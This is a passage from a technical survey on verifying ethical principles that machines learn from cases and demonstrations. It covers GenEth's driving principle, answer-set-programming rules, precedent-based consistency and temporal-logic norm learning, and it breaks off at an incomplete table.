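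The test measures whether people accept the principle's verdicts, so it is validation, although the paper describes the principles as "verified" by it. The validation is also weaker than the 88% agreement suggests, because one of the five respondents was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the system on every question. The other four agreed in 95 of 112 answers, or about 85%.

Of the 28 questions, 17 were also training cases, so the principle was bound to reproduce the verdicts it had learned from them. The other ethicists' agreement on these questions suggests that the verdicts were reasonable, but it does not show how well GenEth generalises from them. The evidence for that is the 44 answers that the four outside ethicists gave to the 11 new questions.

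Only two of the new questions were about driving. In one, the driver is slightly over the speed limit, and in the other, a driver alone in the car starts to brake for a bale of hay. Sampling like this can reveal a fault, but it can't show that there are none. The Andersons expect to improve the result by rewording the questions to make the ethical features clearer. That may remove misunderstandings, but it would raise the score without changing the principle.

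### Checking the driving principle everywhere

A computer can check many properties of the five-clause principle on every possible input instead of a sample, because the principle's language is small. After six cases, differences range from −4 to 4 on collisions, speed and harm, and from −2 to 2 on lane-keeping and autonomy. This gives 9 × 5 × 5 × 9 × 9 = 18,225 possible combinations, which a computer can go through almost instantly.

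| Clause | The first action is preferable if its differences are |
|---|---|
| 1 | lane-keeping at least 1 |
| 2 | preventing collisions at least 1 |
| 3 | preventing imminent harm at least 1 |
| 4 | keeping to the speed limit at least 1, and preventing imminent harm at least −1 |
| 5 | lane-keeping, autonomy, speed limit and imminent harm all at least −1 |

These clauses often make each of two actions preferable to the other. Anderson and Anderson say that GenEth's starting principle makes all actions equally preferable because it holds for every pair of actions in both directions. A principle that holds both ways can therefore be read as expressing a tie. This charitable reading would also turn the contradictions in MedEthEx's rule into ties. Anderson and Anderson are stricter in their earlier paper, where they treat it as an inconsistency if a principle calls one of two equally good actions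 preferable, and raise the minimum until it no longer does. On that view, the driving principle contradicts itself whenever two actions are identical, since clause 5 then holds in both directions.

The results below come from applying the five printed clauses to all 18,225 combinations, and none of them appears in the Andersons' paper. They use the charitable reading, under which one action *ranks above* another if the clauses hold in that direction only.

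The principle is total, meaning that it can compare any two actions. If they differ on lane-keeping, collisions or harm, one of the first three clauses favours whichever is better. If they are equal on all three but differ on speed, clause 4 applies. If they differ only on autonomy, clause 5 favours the one that respects it more. If they don't differ at all, they tie.

The clauses also determine exactly when one action ranks above another. It must be at least as good on lane-keeping, collisions and harm, and must meet one of two further conditions:

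- It is at least two degrees better on preventing harm.
- It is no worse on speed, and at least two degrees better on lane-keeping, autonomy or speed.

It follows that the principle never ranks an action above one that is better at preventing imminent harm, and that the ranking has no cycles. In a cycle, the differences on each duty must add up to zero. No step up the ranking can make lane-keeping, collisions or harm worse, so all three must stay the same. Speed then can't get worse either, so it must also stay the same. That leaves autonomy, which would have to rise by two degrees at every step, and this is impossible in a cycle. A car choosing among many actions will therefore always have at least one that no other action ranks above.

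This principle does not define a transitive relation, although Anderson and Anderson say that a principle can do so and thereby sort actions into groups of equal preference. Suppose three actions score −1, 0 and 1 on lane-keeping and are otherwise equal. The first ties with the second, and the second ties with the third, but the third ranks above the first, so no division into ordered groups can respect both the ties and the ranking. A program that sorted the actions by comparing neighbours could leave the worst one at the top, because each neighbouring pair would tie.

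The principle's main weakness is that it often produces ties. It ranks one action above the other in 5,230 of the 18,225 combinations and ties them in the other 12,995, or 71%. That percentage doesn't predict how often the car would be undecided, because many of these combinations would never arise on a road. But ties are about as common within the dilemma that the principle was built for. In all six cases, taking control and leaving the driver alone differ by two degrees on autonomy. Of the 3,645 combinations with that difference, 2,575 are ties, also 71%. MedEthEx's rule contradicts itself elsewhere, but it selected exactly one action in every case of its own dilemma.

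Some of these ties are alarming. An action that is one degree better on lane-keeping ties with one that is four degrees better on preventing harm, the largest difference the scale allows, because clause 1 favours the first and clause 3 the second. When two actions differ by that much on harm, they still tie two-thirds of the time, because an action cannot rank higher if it is even slightly worse on lane-keeping or collisions.

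So the proof about harm shows less than it seems to. GenEth's starting principle, which ranks all actions equally, would pass the same check, and it would also be total, transitive and free of cycles. A principle can pass by ranking almost no action above another. To exclude such principles, someone must also specify situations in which the safer action has to rank higher.

### What a seventh case would change

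The Andersons acknowledge that six cases are relatively few, that the principle doesn't cover everything an assisted-driving system might need to do, and that more cases would probably refine it. A seventh case could remove the worst tie. Suppose a person is in the road, the driver isn't reacting, and the car can avoid the person only by steering slightly over the lane line. Compared with leaving the driver alone, taking control is one degree worse on lane-keeping, two degrees worse on autonomy and four degrees better on preventing harm. The published principle ties the two actions, but an ethicist would presumably say the car should take control.

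Entering this verdict creates a negative case that clause 1 covers, so GenEth must raise one of that clause's minimums. Raising either of two by one degree is enough. Repair A requires lane-keeping to be at least 2, instead of 1. Repair B leaves lane-keeping at 1 but also requires harm to be at least −3. Both repairs agree with all seven cases, so the guarantee gives no reason to choose between them. The same exhaustive check shows that they differ on other cases.

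| Property | Published | Repair A | Repair B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | yes | yes | yes |
| Ranking has no cycles | yes | yes | yes |
| Never ranks the action worse on harm higher | yes | yes | yes |
| If A ranks above B and B above C, A ranks above C | yes | no | yes |
| Ties are transitive | no | no | no |
| Ties 1 degree of lane-keeping with 4 of harm prevention | yes | no | no |
| Ties 1 degree of lane-keeping with 3 of harm prevention | yes | no | yes |
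| Ties 2 degrees of lane-keeping with 4 of harm prevention | yes | yes | no |
| Number of ties | 12,995 | 11,305 | 12,095 |

Repair A removes more ties, but its ranking is no longer transitive. Suppose three actions differ only on lane-keeping and autonomy, where the first scores 0 and 1 respectively, the second 1 and −1, and the third −1 and 1. Repair A ranks the first above the second and the second above the third, but ties the first with the third.

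Nobody could tell from the seventh case alone that this would happen. GenEth restarts from the lowest minimums whenever it receives a new case, so other clauses may change too. If the case introduces a new duty or a wider scale, it also creates situations that the earlier checks never covered. The driving example grew from 125 combinations after the first case to 3,125 after the third, 10,125 after the fourth and 18,225 after the fifth. Any proof about the old principle has to be run again on the new one. Hand-written rules also need to be rechecked after a change, since a repair can introduce a new fault, but learning makes revisions routine.

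A solver can help with revisions by finding the situations in which two principles disagree. In their earlier paper, Anderson and Anderson used GenEth to relearn the principle MedEthEx had found, and report that the two give "equivalent responses" for the medication dilemma. Comparing the clauses confirms this for every situation the new principle's scale can express, but that scale limits differences in autonomy to two degrees. On MedEthEx's wider scale, the two can disagree. If one action is three degrees better on autonomy and one degree worse on preventing harm, MedEthEx's rule ranks it higher, while the relearned clauses give a tie.

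### Would weights have been safer?

A weighted sum would have avoided the problems with ordering. It multiplies each duty's score by a fixed weight, adds the results and prefers the action with the higher sum. Because it compares actions by a single number, its ordering is total and transitive whatever the weights are. Anderson and Anderson rejected weighted sums, saying that their earlier work with MedEthEx had proved that weights can't capture how duties interact.

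But weights are enough for the driving cases. Weights of 1 each for collisions, autonomy and speed, 2 for lane-keeping, and 15 for imminent harm give the right verdict in all six of the Andersons' cases and in the seventh case above. They also never favour the action that is worse at preventing imminent harm, since the other four duties together can contribute at most 14 points. The clauses fail to produce an orderly ranking because of the form GenEth uses, not because the cases rule one out.

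This doesn't make the weighted rule a better ethical principle. It has the car take control for even the smallest reduction in harm, regardless of the driver's autonomy or any other consideration, and ethicists might well object. A lower weight for harm would let other considerations outweigh a small reduction in harm, but then the proof about harm would fail. The six cases don't determine which weight is right, so someone has to judge more cases or choose the weight directly.

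### Learning from one case at a time

GenEth relearns its principle whenever it receives a new case, while other systems revise the rules they already have. One of these is the customer-service chatbot described in *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2019). It uses *answer set programming*, a form of logic programming that handles exceptions through conditions of the form "unless there is reason to believe otherwise". A solver computes the program's *answer sets*, the sets of conclusions that the program supports.

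In the worked example, a trainer shows the system a series of replies and says whether each is unethical. The first reply presents a product as a healthy way to lose weight, without evidence, and the trainer labels it unethical. The system's first rule is that every reply is unethical. The second reply has supporting evidence and the trainer accepts it, so the system narrows the rule to replies without evidence. The third exploits the customer's emotions and spreads a false belief ("without our product you become fat"), and the trainer labels it unethical. The fourth exploits emotions but spreads no false belief, and the trainer accepts it. The system now has two rules, that a reply is unethical if it lacks supporting evidence and that a reply is unethical if it spreads a false belief.

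In this example, the rule stays the same after the third reply but doesn't cover that reply, because the recorded facts about it don't include a lack of evidence. A simple check would find this gap, which remains until the revision after the fourth reply. The gap may be a mistake in the example rather than a flaw in the algorithm. Either way, a system that uses its rules while still learning needs to check them against all earlier cases after each revision.

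The two rules are easy to check in full because they depend on only three yes-or-no conditions: whether the reply lacks evidence, exploits emotions or spreads a false belief. The rules forbid six of the eight possible combinations. They allow a reply that exploits the customer's emotions if it is accurate and supported by evidence, yet Dyoub and colleagues say it is unethical to manipulate customers by evoking emotions such as fear. The trainer accepted the fourth reply, which is of this kind, so no rule that agrees with the cases can forbid all such replies. The fault lies either in the verdict or in the description of the reply, which may not distinguish manipulation from an ordinary emotional appeal.

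These rules can't contradict each other, because they can only classify replies as unethical, never as acceptable. If the chatbot treats every other reply as acceptable, every reply gets a verdict, but "acceptable" often means only that no rule covers the reply. For example, a reply that insults the customer would pass, because none of the three conditions mentions insults.

Larger answer set programs can go wrong in ways that GenEth's clauses cannot. A program may have no answer set, and so support no conclusions, or it may have several that conflict. Suppose one rule makes a reply acceptable unless it is unethical, and another makes it unethical unless it is acceptable. The program then has two answer sets, one where the reply is acceptable and one where it is unethical. A check for global consistency and totality has to confirm that every situation has at least one answer set and that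 all the answer sets for that situation give the same verdict. Dyoub and colleagues ran only a preliminary experiment on a small set of examples and left tests in real conversations for future work.

### Keeping precedents consistent

Another approach checks each judgement before adding it to the set. It comes from research on legal precedent, where later courts must respect earlier decisions. *Normative Reasoning for AI* (Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues, 2023) includes a summary of a talk by the philosopher Ilaria Canavotto on applying it to machine ethics. She developed the idea with John Horty and Eric Pacuit, and they intend it for a robot childminder.

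The method describes a situation by its *factors*, each of which favours one of two decisions. For the care robot, "the patient is competent" might favour accepting a refusal, while "her life is at risk" and "she is misinformed" favour trying again. Whoever makes the decision also gives a reason, which is one or more of the factors that favour it. If a competent patient whose life is at risk refuses treatment, and a nurse decides that the robot should accept the refusal because the patient is competent, the nurse has ranked competence above the risk to life.

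Later, another competent patient refuses. Her life is also at risk, and she is misinformed. If the nurse wants the robot to try again, the nurse can't give the risk to life as the only reason, because this would rank it above competence and contradict the first decision. The nurse can give the risk and the misinformation together, since the first case involved no misinformation. The nurse could also decide that the robot should accept the refusal. The set of precedents is *consistent* if it never ranks one reason both above and below another, and a new decision is permissible only if adding it keeps the set consistent.

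Canavotto, in *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases*, proves that at least one permissible decision always exists. To see why this holds when the existing set of decisions is consistent, suppose the nurse gives every factor on her side as her reason, which is the most cautious choice. An earlier decision blocks this only if all of those factors were also present then and lost to a reason that is present now. If earlier decisions blocked both options in this way, they would contradict each other, which is impossible in a consistent set. So anyone who starts with no precedents and accepts only permissible decisions will never reach an inconsistency or a case with no permissible decision.

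This guarantee is stronger than GenEth's because it covers every situation the factors can describe and still holds as cases are added. The check also takes little computation. With ten factors on each side, there are more than a million pairs of opposing reasons, but Canavotto explains that it is enough to compare the reasons actually given in opposing cases. With 30 precedents on each side, that means 900 comparisons.

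But consistency doesn't determine which decision is right. In any situation, the precedents either require one of the two decisions or allow both, and when there are few precedents, they will often allow both. They can also entrench a mistake. If the first nurse had decided that the robot should try again because of the risk to life, the method would require the same decision for every later patient with exactly the same factors.

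Real collections of judgements are rarely consistent. Morello and Ciabattoni, in *A Bayesian View of the Result Model*, call the usual assumption of consistency unrealistic. People have different values, borderline cases can go either way, and the factors may miss important distinctions. In the legal cases they examined about police searches of cars for drugs, the factor "vehicle contents suggest drugs" covered both a strong smell of marijuana and a faint odour. Courts treated the two differently, so the cases appeared to contradict each other. GenEth's remedy is to ask for a finer scale, which works only if someone is available to supply one.

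Horty suggested requiring only that a new decision add no new inconsistencies to those already among the precedents. Canavotto proves that, under this requirement, a permissible decision still always exists and the precedents never require both decisions at once. Morello and Ciabattoni consider three ways of predicting decisions from conflicting precedents. One abstains whenever the relevant precedents disagree, another takes a majority vote, and the third gives more weight to precedents that other cases have tended to follow. Abstaining avoids choosing between conflicting precedents, but the method then no longer gives a verdict in every case. Voting settles more cases, though the winning verdict may still contradict some of the precedents.

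Canavotto and Horty, in *The Importance of Intermediate Factors*, describe an extension of the method in which basic facts support intermediate factors, which then bear on the larger issue. Competence, for instance, would depend on simpler facts about the patient. This is closer to how people reason, but the precedents then contain more judgements that must be consistent.

A more basic objection to borrowing from law is that, according to *Defeasible Case-Based Reasoning in Ethics* (2026), precedents in ethics do not strictly bind later decisions. They support arguments that other arguments can defeat. A nurse who now thinks an earlier decision was wrong has no obvious duty to repeat it. If she may set it aside, the proof of lasting consistency does not apply to her decisions, because it assumes she will follow precedent.

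### Which rule languages can be checked?

All the checks described so far were sure to finish because the number of situations was finite. GenEth's bounded scores, yes-or-no conditions like the chatbot's, and a fixed list of factors all produce a finite number of situations. So do answer set programs if they mention a fixed, finite list of objects and can't construct new ones. As with SLEEC rules, a solver may still be slow when there are many conditions.

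Rules can sometimes be checked even when the number of possible situations is infinite. If scores had no upper or lower limit, a solver could still check GenEth's clauses for contradictions and gaps, because the clauses only subtract numbers and compare the results with constants. Questions about adding and comparing whole numbers are *decidable*, meaning that some procedure always answers them correctly in a finite time. No such procedure exists if rules can also multiply unknown whole numbers together.

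The same limit applies to the most expressive rules that inductive logic programming can learn. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, list among the method's advantages its ability to learn relations between objects and even recursive rules, which refer to themselves. Under a recursive rule, a robot might be responsible for a harm if it caused the harm or caused another agent to become responsible for it. A solver can check this rule in every situation that involves a fixed list of agents and events. But logic programs that combine recursion with the ability to construct new objects without limit can carry out any computation, so no procedure can decide in general whether they ever produce contradictory verdicts.

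GenEth's language is far more restricted. Anderson and Anderson argue that ethical principles don't need relations of this kind, because a list of features with degrees can capture what matters, and the program can add features as needed. If they are right, little is lost by using only rules that a solver can check completely. Otherwise, some principles that people would want a machine to learn can't be expressed in a language like GenEth's, and a richer language may make it impossible to guarantee that a check will finish.

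## Can norms learned as temporal logic formulas be model checked?

GenEth's clauses compare two actions at a single moment, so they can't express a norm about the order of events, such as "don't stop vacuuming until the room is clean". *Linear temporal logic*, which has the operators always, eventually, next and until, can express such norms. Algorithms can still decide whether some run satisfies a formula, and whether every run of a finite model does. If a machine learned its norms as temporal formulas, people could check them with the tools they already use for hand-written rules.

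Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, tried to learn such formulas by watching an agent that already follows the norm. Systems that learn from a demonstrator usually infer a *reward function*, which gives a number to each state or action. Kasenberg and Scheutz cite two objections to using reward functions for ethical behaviour. People find these functions hard to understand and correct, and some moral and social goals depend on the order of events in ways that rewards may not capture.

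### Measuring how badly a run breaks a norm

The learner receives recorded runs and a model of the demonstrator's world, which lists the states, the available actions and the probability of each outcome. It searches for a formula that the demonstrator seems to have been trying to satisfy. A yes-or-no test of whether each run satisfies the formula would be too crude, because demonstrators sometimes fail. It would treat a nurse who makes one loud noise the same as a nurse who is loud all night, since both have broken the norm "the ward is always quiet".

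Kasenberg and Scheutz therefore define a *violation cost*. It is the smallest discounted number of steps that the learner must skip for the rest of the run to satisfy the formula:

cost = the minimum of Σ γᵗ over the skipped steps t, among all ways of skipping steps that leave a run satisfying the formula

The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1, so later steps count for less. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the ward is noisy only at steps 1 and 3, counting from 0. Skipping those two steps leaves a quiet run, so the cost is 0.9 + 0.9³, or about 1.63. If the ward were noisy at every step, the cost would be 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which adds up to 10.

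The formula "always true" has zero cost on every run, so a low cost alone isn't enough to select a formula. The learner therefore subtracts the expected cost for an agent that acts at random. A lower result means that the formula better separates the demonstrator from random behaviour. The formulas describe infinite runs but recordings are finite, so the method models the demonstrator as acting at random after the recording stops. Kasenberg and Scheutz concede that this is probably wrong, but assuming continued obedience would make every formula look better than it is.

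Two versions of the score were tried. The *state-based* version depends only on what happened, while the *action-based* version depends on what the demonstrator could have expected to happen. The action-based version builds a policy that chooses at random among the actions the demonstrator took in each situation, and uses the model to calculate that policy's expected cost.

The learner also selects for short formulas, measured by the number of symbols. A formula that fits better may be longer, so the learner keeps every formula that no other candidate beats on both fit and length. Kasenberg and Scheutz used a genetic search to find candidates. It starts with 100 formulas and runs for 50 generations, favouring the best formulas and making new ones by swapping parts between formulas and changing parts at random. They considered only formulas that begin with "always", and ran the search 20 times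 for each version of the score.

### SlimChance and CleaningWorld

The first test world, SlimChance, has a good state and a bad state. An agent that tries to reach the good state succeeds 1% of the time, and an agent that doesn't try always ends up in the bad one. The demonstrator, whose norm is "always good", tried at every step, but its three recorded runs of ten steps contain only one good state.

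The state-based search returned "always false", a norm that nothing can satisfy, in 18 of the 20 runs, and "always good" in the other two. The two formulas are equally long and score almost the same, because the learner has to skip nearly every recorded step to satisfy "always good" and every step to satisfy "always false". The states alone barely distinguish a demonstrator who rarely succeeds from one with an impossible norm. The action-based search found "always good" in all 20 runs, because the demonstrator's constant trying distinguishes it from a random agent.

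Finding the norm here means only that it was among the formulas the search kept. Some runs also kept longer formulas that fit better, and Kasenberg and Scheutz leave designers to decide how much better a formula must fit to justify an extra symbol. The paper doesn't mention that the four longer formulas in its table are logically equivalent, since each requires that there are never two bad states in a row. A designer who cared most about fit would therefore have chosen a weaker norm than the true one. One of the four scores −0.49 and the others −0.94, probably because the learner uses an automaton to score each formula, and equivalent formulas can produce different automata.

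CleaningWorld, the second test, has 77 states and a vacuuming robot with a small battery. The norm is "always: (next vacuum) until clean", which means that whenever the room is dirty, the robot must vacuum at every step until the room is clean. The robot starts with five units of dirt and three units of charge, and each step of vacuuming removes one unit of dirt and uses one unit of charge. It has to stop twice to recharge, and the recording ends with one unit of dirt left. The world has no randomness, so the three demonstrations were identical.

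Both versions of the search returned "always clean" and "always eventually clean" in all 20 runs, and neither returned the true norm. The search generated the true norm but discarded it, because "always eventually clean" has three symbols instead of five and fits slightly better (−75.16 against −75.11 on the action-based score). A more thorough search would have returned the same formulas, since the scoring favours the wrong one.

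Kasenberg and Scheutz reply that the simpler formulas, especially "always clean", arguably describe the demonstrator better because they are shorter and produce the same behaviour. That is plausible for "always clean" if the robot minimises violation cost, since every dirty step adds to the cost and cleaning sooner therefore lowers it. It doesn't hold for "always eventually clean", because that formula assigns no cost to delay.

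In this tiny world, the action-based search took about nine hours on average and the state-based search took more than five. Kasenberg and Scheutz say the method is certainly intractable for much larger problems. They concede that a reward function could represent the true norm in both worlds, and that existing methods would probably have learned it faster.

### What a checker can do with the learned formulas

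A satisfiability checker rejects "always false" because no run satisfies it. It can also detect when two differently written formulas express the same norm, which would have reduced the five action-based results in SlimChance to two.

A stricter test that rejected any formula that no run of the demonstrator's own world can satisfy would throw out the true norm in both SlimChance and CleaningWorld, because the demonstrators were following norms that they could approach but never fully satisfy. The SlimChance recordings begin in the bad state, so no run from there satisfies "always good". In CleaningWorld, a robot that vacuums without stopping has a flat battery after three steps, with two units of dirt left.

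Model checking a robot against a learned formula works exactly as it does for a written one. For "always eventually clean", the steps are as follows:

1. Negate the formula. A run breaks the norm if, from some point on, the room is never clean again.
2. Translate the negation into an automaton that recognises such runs. Two states are enough. The automaton stays in the first until it guesses that the room will never be clean again, then moves to the second, where it can remain only while the room is dirty.
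3. Combine the automaton with the model by pairing each of the 77 world states with each of the two automaton states, which gives at most 154 pairs.
4. Search the pairs for a counterexample, which here is a reachable loop in which the automaton stays in its second state.

If the model lets the robot choose any action, the checker finds a loop in which the robot sits on its charger forever in a dirty room. The proof succeeds if the model includes a controller that vacuums, recharges and resumes as the demonstrator did, because this controller rules out the loop.

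The same controller fails "always clean" immediately because the room starts dirty. The search returned both formulas every time, but the robot satisfies one and violates the other. Model checking gives the correct result for each formula but cannot determine which one is the norm.

### A run that satisfies the learned norm and breaks the true one

Suppose the robot begins where the demonstrations ended, off its charger, with one unit of dirt to remove and three units of charge. It waits for one step and then vacuums.

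| Step | Last action | Dirt | Charge | Room clean? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 1 | 3 | no |
| 1 | wait | 1 | 2 | no |
| 2 | vacuum | 0 | 1 | yes |

Nothing in this world makes the room dirty again, so it stays clean from step 2 onwards and the run satisfies the learned formula, "always eventually clean". But the run breaks the true norm at step 0, when the room is dirty and the robot doesn't vacuum next. The robot could have obeyed the true norm by vacuuming straight away. The learned formula would still hold if the robot waited on its charger for a thousand steps before vacuuming.

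A solver can prove that any run satisfying "always clean" satisfies the true norm, and that any run satisfying the true norm satisfies "always eventually clean". The first learned formula is therefore too strict and the second too lax. But the proof requires the true formula, and someone who had it wouldn't need to learn it from demonstrations.

### Conflicts between norms

A robot will usually have several norms, perhaps learned from different people. Kasenberg and Scheutz allow for several demonstrators but assume they all have the same objectives. *Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) examines what happens when temporal norms conflict, but in its system people state the norms instead of demonstrating them.

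In their example, a robot goes to a shop that sells a pair of glasses and a watch. One norm requires it to leave with everything, and another forbids it from leaving with anything it hasn't bought. It has enough money for only one item. A satisfiability checker given only the two norms will find no conflict, because a robot with more money could obey both. The conflict appears only when the check includes a model of the shop and the robot's budget, since no run of that model satisfies both norms.

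The robot resolves the conflict by ranking the ban on theft above the shopping norm, so it buys one item and leaves the other. A robot that learned its norms from behaviour would have to learn this ranking too, and recordings of shoppers who could afford everything would contain no evidence of it. Kasenberg and colleagues' system avoids the problem by assuming that a new norm outranks all earlier ones, so the order of instructions matters. If the user gave the ban on theft first and the shopping norm second, the robot would presumably steal. Kasenberg and colleagues suggest that future systems might let only trusted users remove norms, and might make some moral norms impossible to remove.

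### Finding the smallest formula

The genetic search does not guarantee that it has found the best formula. *Learning Linear Temporal Properties* (Neider and Gavran, 2018) provides such a guarantee for a related problem, in which the learner has examples of both acceptable and unacceptable runs. Its algorithm uses a satisfiability solver to check whether any formula of size 1 accepts all the acceptable runs and rejects all the unacceptable ones, then does the same for size 2, and so on. The first formula it finds is consistent and complete relative to the cases, and no smaller formula is. Without this preference for small formulas, a learner could list the differences between the examples, which would fit them perfectly but be of little use for anything else.

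There may still be several smallest formulas with different meanings. Suppose that in one acceptable run the care robot waits and then calls the nurse, and in one unacceptable run it waits twice. The formulas "next, call the nurse" and "eventually, call the nurse" both fit these examples, and no shorter formula does. The first requires the robot to call at the next step, while the second allows any finite delay. Neider and Gavran's algorithm can list such alternatives but provides no basis for choosing among them.

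Finding even one smallest formula is hard. In *The Complexity of Learning Linear Temporal Formulas from Examples* (2021), Fijalkow and Lagarde proved that the problem is NP-complete for three restricted versions of the language, so, as with checking SLEEC rules, no known method is fast in every case. In *Learning temporal formulas from examples is hard* (2023), Mascle, Fijalkow and Lagarde extended the result to most combinations of "always", "eventually", "next", "and" and "or". The problem is already hard if formulas can combine "eventually" with "and", or "always" with "or", even with only three kinds of event. *Learning Temporal Properties is NP-hard* (2023) covers the full language, including "until".

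Mascle and colleagues also give an upper limit on the number of formulas a simple enumeration would have to try. With two kinds of event, the limit is about 17 million for formulas of up to five symbols and about 300 trillion for up to ten. The size of this search doesn't make a learned formula harder to check once found. But it means learners will tend to return short norms, and CleaningWorld shows that a slightly longer one may be correct.

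These guarantees also assume that the recordings are accurate. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) drops that assumption. Its learner considers every run that differs from a recording by at most a fixed number of true-or-false facts, and looks for a small formula that fits at least one run in each group. For a two-step recording with two facts per step, allowing one error gives five candidate runs. In the paper's tests, when the recordings contained errors, this method recovered formulas closer to the true ones than earlier methods did. But the guarantee is weaker, because the formula needn't fit what the sensors recorded. If a nurse really did use force once, a learner that allows one error could count that as a sensor error and return the rule that nurses never use force.

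### Asking a teacher

If two formulas fit the same examples, the learner can search for a run that satisfies only one of them and have a person judge whether that run is acceptable. For example, a run in which the robot waits twice before calling the nurse would distinguish a formula that uses "next" from one that uses "eventually".

In *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues (2021) report identifying tasks, represented as automata, from only one or two demonstrations. Their algorithm guesses labels for other runs in a way that makes the demonstrations more likely, then looks for tasks that fit those labels. A teacher can supply labels instead, as in *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020), which combines demonstrations with a teacher's assessments of the robot's own attempts.

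Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries*, cite evidence that people are relatively bad at judging whether a single run is acceptable, and more reliable when they compare two runs. However, a comparison gives the learner less information. In their simulated robot task, avoiding one direct judgement took about two extra comparisons on average. Their method also assumes that the teacher never prefers an unacceptable run to an acceptable one. Someone who thinks a robot should never wake the ward might still prefer a run in which it wakes everyone and saves a patient to one in which it does neither. The algorithm can detect contradictory answers and set them aside, but here the contradiction might mean that the norm needs an exception.

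Roy and Huang (2026) prove a stronger result in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*. Their learner lists every formula up to a certain size that fits the teacher's answers so far. It then finds a run that satisfies one of these formulas but not another, and queries the teacher about it. Each answer eliminates at least one formula. The learner ends with a formula equivalent to the true one if the true formula is on the original list, the teacher makes no mistakes, and the learner compares all the remaining formulas.

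In one example, a robot must deliver each object it picks up before picking up another. To test a looser rule, the learner asks about a run in which the robot picks up twice and then delivers. The teacher rejects the run, which eliminates the looser rule. Across 36 test formulas, the learner always found the right one when it compared all rival formulas. When it could ask about any sequence of events, it needed an average of 6.2 questions beyond an initial ten, even though some searches involved millions of candidates. Memory is a tighter limit than the number of questions. In one test, allowing formulas of up to nine symbols produced 31 million candidates and took 3.4 gigabytes.

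The teacher in these tests was a program that already had the true formula, so the results don't show how well the method would work with human teachers. The proof is also limited when the learner can ask only about runs that are possible in a particular environment. In a simulated taxi world, the learner can't distinguish "eventually deliver the passenger" from "eventually pick up the passenger and then deliver", because the taxi can't deliver a passenger it hasn't picked up. Either formula works in that world, but in another environment the two could judge the same run differently.

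Asking about the run in which the vacuuming robot waits before cleaning would help in CleaningWorld, because one answer would rule out "always eventually clean". But if the learner could ask only about runs from the original starting point, with five units of dirt and three of charge, a teacher who applied the true norm strictly would reject all of them, and "always false" would fit every answer. So the learner has to be able to vary the starting conditions. Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest something similar for future work, in which the learner invents new situations and asks the demonstrator to act in them.

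Random testing is a poor substitute for comparing all the rival formulas. Roy and Huang tested a faster version of their learner that compares only three at a time, and it returned the wrong formula in 135 runs in the simulated environments. Sixty random tests of each formula exposed 3 of these errors, and 300 exposed 21. The wrong formulas that went undetected disagreed with the true ones on at most 0.2% of random runs, but an ethical norm may matter most in situations that are just as rare.

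Language models offer another way to get information from a teacher. The survey *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) describes growing interest in using them to translate ordinary language into temporal logic. *Learning Automata from Examples using Natural Language Oracles* (2024) combines examples with answers in natural language. Roy and Huang's learner can also accept hints such as "every pickup must be followed by a delivery". They suggest a language model could translate these hints into formulas, but they didn't test one and assumed the translations were correct.

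In tests with wrong hints, the learner still found the right formula every time if it used the hint only to decide which rival formulas to compare first. If it used the hint to narrow the search, its success rate fell to between 54% and 74%, because it could settle on a formula that fitted all the answers before it considered the right one. A language model can therefore safely suggest where to look first, provided the learner still compares all the rivals. If the model's translations can exclude formulas, someone has to check the translations as well.

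## What can be checked about constraints inferred from behaviour?

Learning a temporal formula can mean comparing millions of candidates. The search is simpler if the learner looks only for prohibitions, meaning states the agent must never enter and actions it must never take. *Constraint inference* finds prohibitions by assuming that the learner already knows what the demonstrator wants. For example, if nurses want patients to take their medicine quickly, hiding a pill in the food would serve that goal. If no nurse in the records does this, a prohibition would explain why. The nurses never post pills to patients either, but that needs no explanation because posting them would be slow.

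### Finding the prohibitions

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this reasoning into a calculation. The learner has a finite model of the world and a known reward, which gives every run ξ a total R(ξ). It assumes that the demonstrator chooses better runs more often, with probability proportional to e raised to the power R(ξ). A constraint C removes the runs that break it, and the remaining runs share out their probability. For N demonstrations,

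P(demonstrations | C) = (1 / Z(C)ᴺ) × the product, over the demonstrated runs ξ, of e^R(ξ) × [1 if ξ obeys C, otherwise 0]

Here Z(C) is the sum of e^R(ξ) over all runs that obey C. Forbidding a run that nobody demonstrated makes Z(C) smaller, which makes every demonstrated run more likely. Forbidding a demonstrated run makes the product zero. The best constraint is therefore the one that removes the most probability without forbidding any demonstrated run.

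Taken literally, this rule forbids everything the demonstrators didn't do. Scobee and Sastry suggest limiting the learner to a library of plausible prohibitions, or penalising large sets of them. Their algorithm adds one prohibition at a time and stops when the fit to the demonstrations improves by less than a chosen threshold. They prove that after two additions it has removed at least 75% of the probability that the best pair of prohibitions would remove, and that this figure never falls below 63% however many it adds. The proof concerns how well the prohibitions account for the behaviour, and prohibitions the demonstrators had never heard of could account for it perfectly.

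In a simulated 9-by-9 grid with 100 demonstrations, the algorithm found most of the true constraints but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. Demonstrations would rarely have included that move even without the ban, because the goal lay to the right. With fewer demonstrations or a lower threshold, the algorithm returned more false constraints. Scobee and Sastry then tested it on recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. It detected the obstacle but missed some of its squares and marked three free squares as forbidden.

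The missed diagonal matters for ethics because a prohibition that nobody is tempted to break has no visible effect on behaviour. If a hospital bans robots from its chapel, and going through the chapel would be a long detour, the learner will probably leave the ban out. The robot will then drive through the chapel if building work later makes that the shortest route.

### A worked example

Suppose a care robot learns from porters who carry medicine from the pharmacy to a ward. Four corridors, A, B, C and D, are equally good, and the true norm forbids only C. The porters spread their trips evenly over A, B and D. The chance that five recorded trips all miss D is (2/3)⁵, or about 13%. Suppose this happens, with three trips through A and two through B.

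| Forbidden | Corridors left | Probability of the five trips |
|---|---|---|
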